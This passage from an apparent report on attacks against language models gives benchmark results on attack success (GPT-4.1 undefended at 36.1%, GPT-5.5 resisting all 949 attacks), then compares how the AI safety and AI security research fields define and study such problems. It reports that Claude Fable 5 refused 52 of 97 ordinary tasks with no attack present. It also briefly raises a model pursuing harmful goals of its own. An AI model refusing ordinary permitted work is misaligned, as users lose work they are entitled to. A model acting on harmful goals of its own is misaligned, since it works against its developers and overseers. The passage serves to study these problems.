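The averages combine very different results for individual models. When GPT-4.1 had no protection, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against it, while GPT-5.5 resisted all 949. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger adaptive attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5. Fixed benchmarks had misled researchers about image defences in a similar way. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even with no attack present, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

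### AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers also study how language models behave under attack. They originally worried mainly about keeping very capable future systems under control and beneficial to people. They now work on many of the same problems as the researchers in this report, but often use different terms.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, propose to separate the two terms by intent: safety means avoiding unintended harm, and security means withstanding deliberate attacks. They illustrate the difference with the ways of protecting a message. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals whether a noisy line has garbled it. It is useless against someone who alters the message and recomputes the checksum, so security engineers use a code that requires a secret key to compute.

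Many people do not use "safety" and "security" as Lin and colleagues do. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, counts malicious use as a safety problem, and some researchers treat adversarial robustness as a branch of safety. Lin and colleagues would call it a safety failure if a chatbot gave wrong medical advice, and a security failure if an attacker tricked it into writing malicious software. But in the second case, the attacker is getting round rules that developers introduced for safety, and somebody has to decide what those rules forbid. Schwinn and colleagues call this mixture of safety and security "adversarial alignment". The distinction is also hard to apply to a model that pursues harmful goals of its own. Its developers did not intend the harm and no outsider is attacking, but the model may behave like an opponent.

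In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) called for the fields of AI safety and AI security to work together. Lin and colleagues report that the paper found the two fields had developed somewhat separately and lacked agreed definitions. Its 25 authors included Dawn Song, who came from computer security, and Edoardo Debenedetti, the first author of the CaMeL paper. Such collaborations continued, and one of the people who tested CaMeL on teams of agents works at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers.

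There is little evidence of how common this is. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) mapped the terms in the titles and abstracts of peer-reviewed safety papers and found four clusters, one of which reflected a growing interest in cybersecurity. This shows that the fields share a subject, but people who never work together can use the same terms.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used a better method, a co-authorship network, but compared AI safety with AI ethics. It covers 4,564 people and excludes everyone with only one paper, about 78% of the authors in the data. A similar study of safety and security could show how many people publish in both, but the same rule would exclude anyone whose only paper was a joint one.
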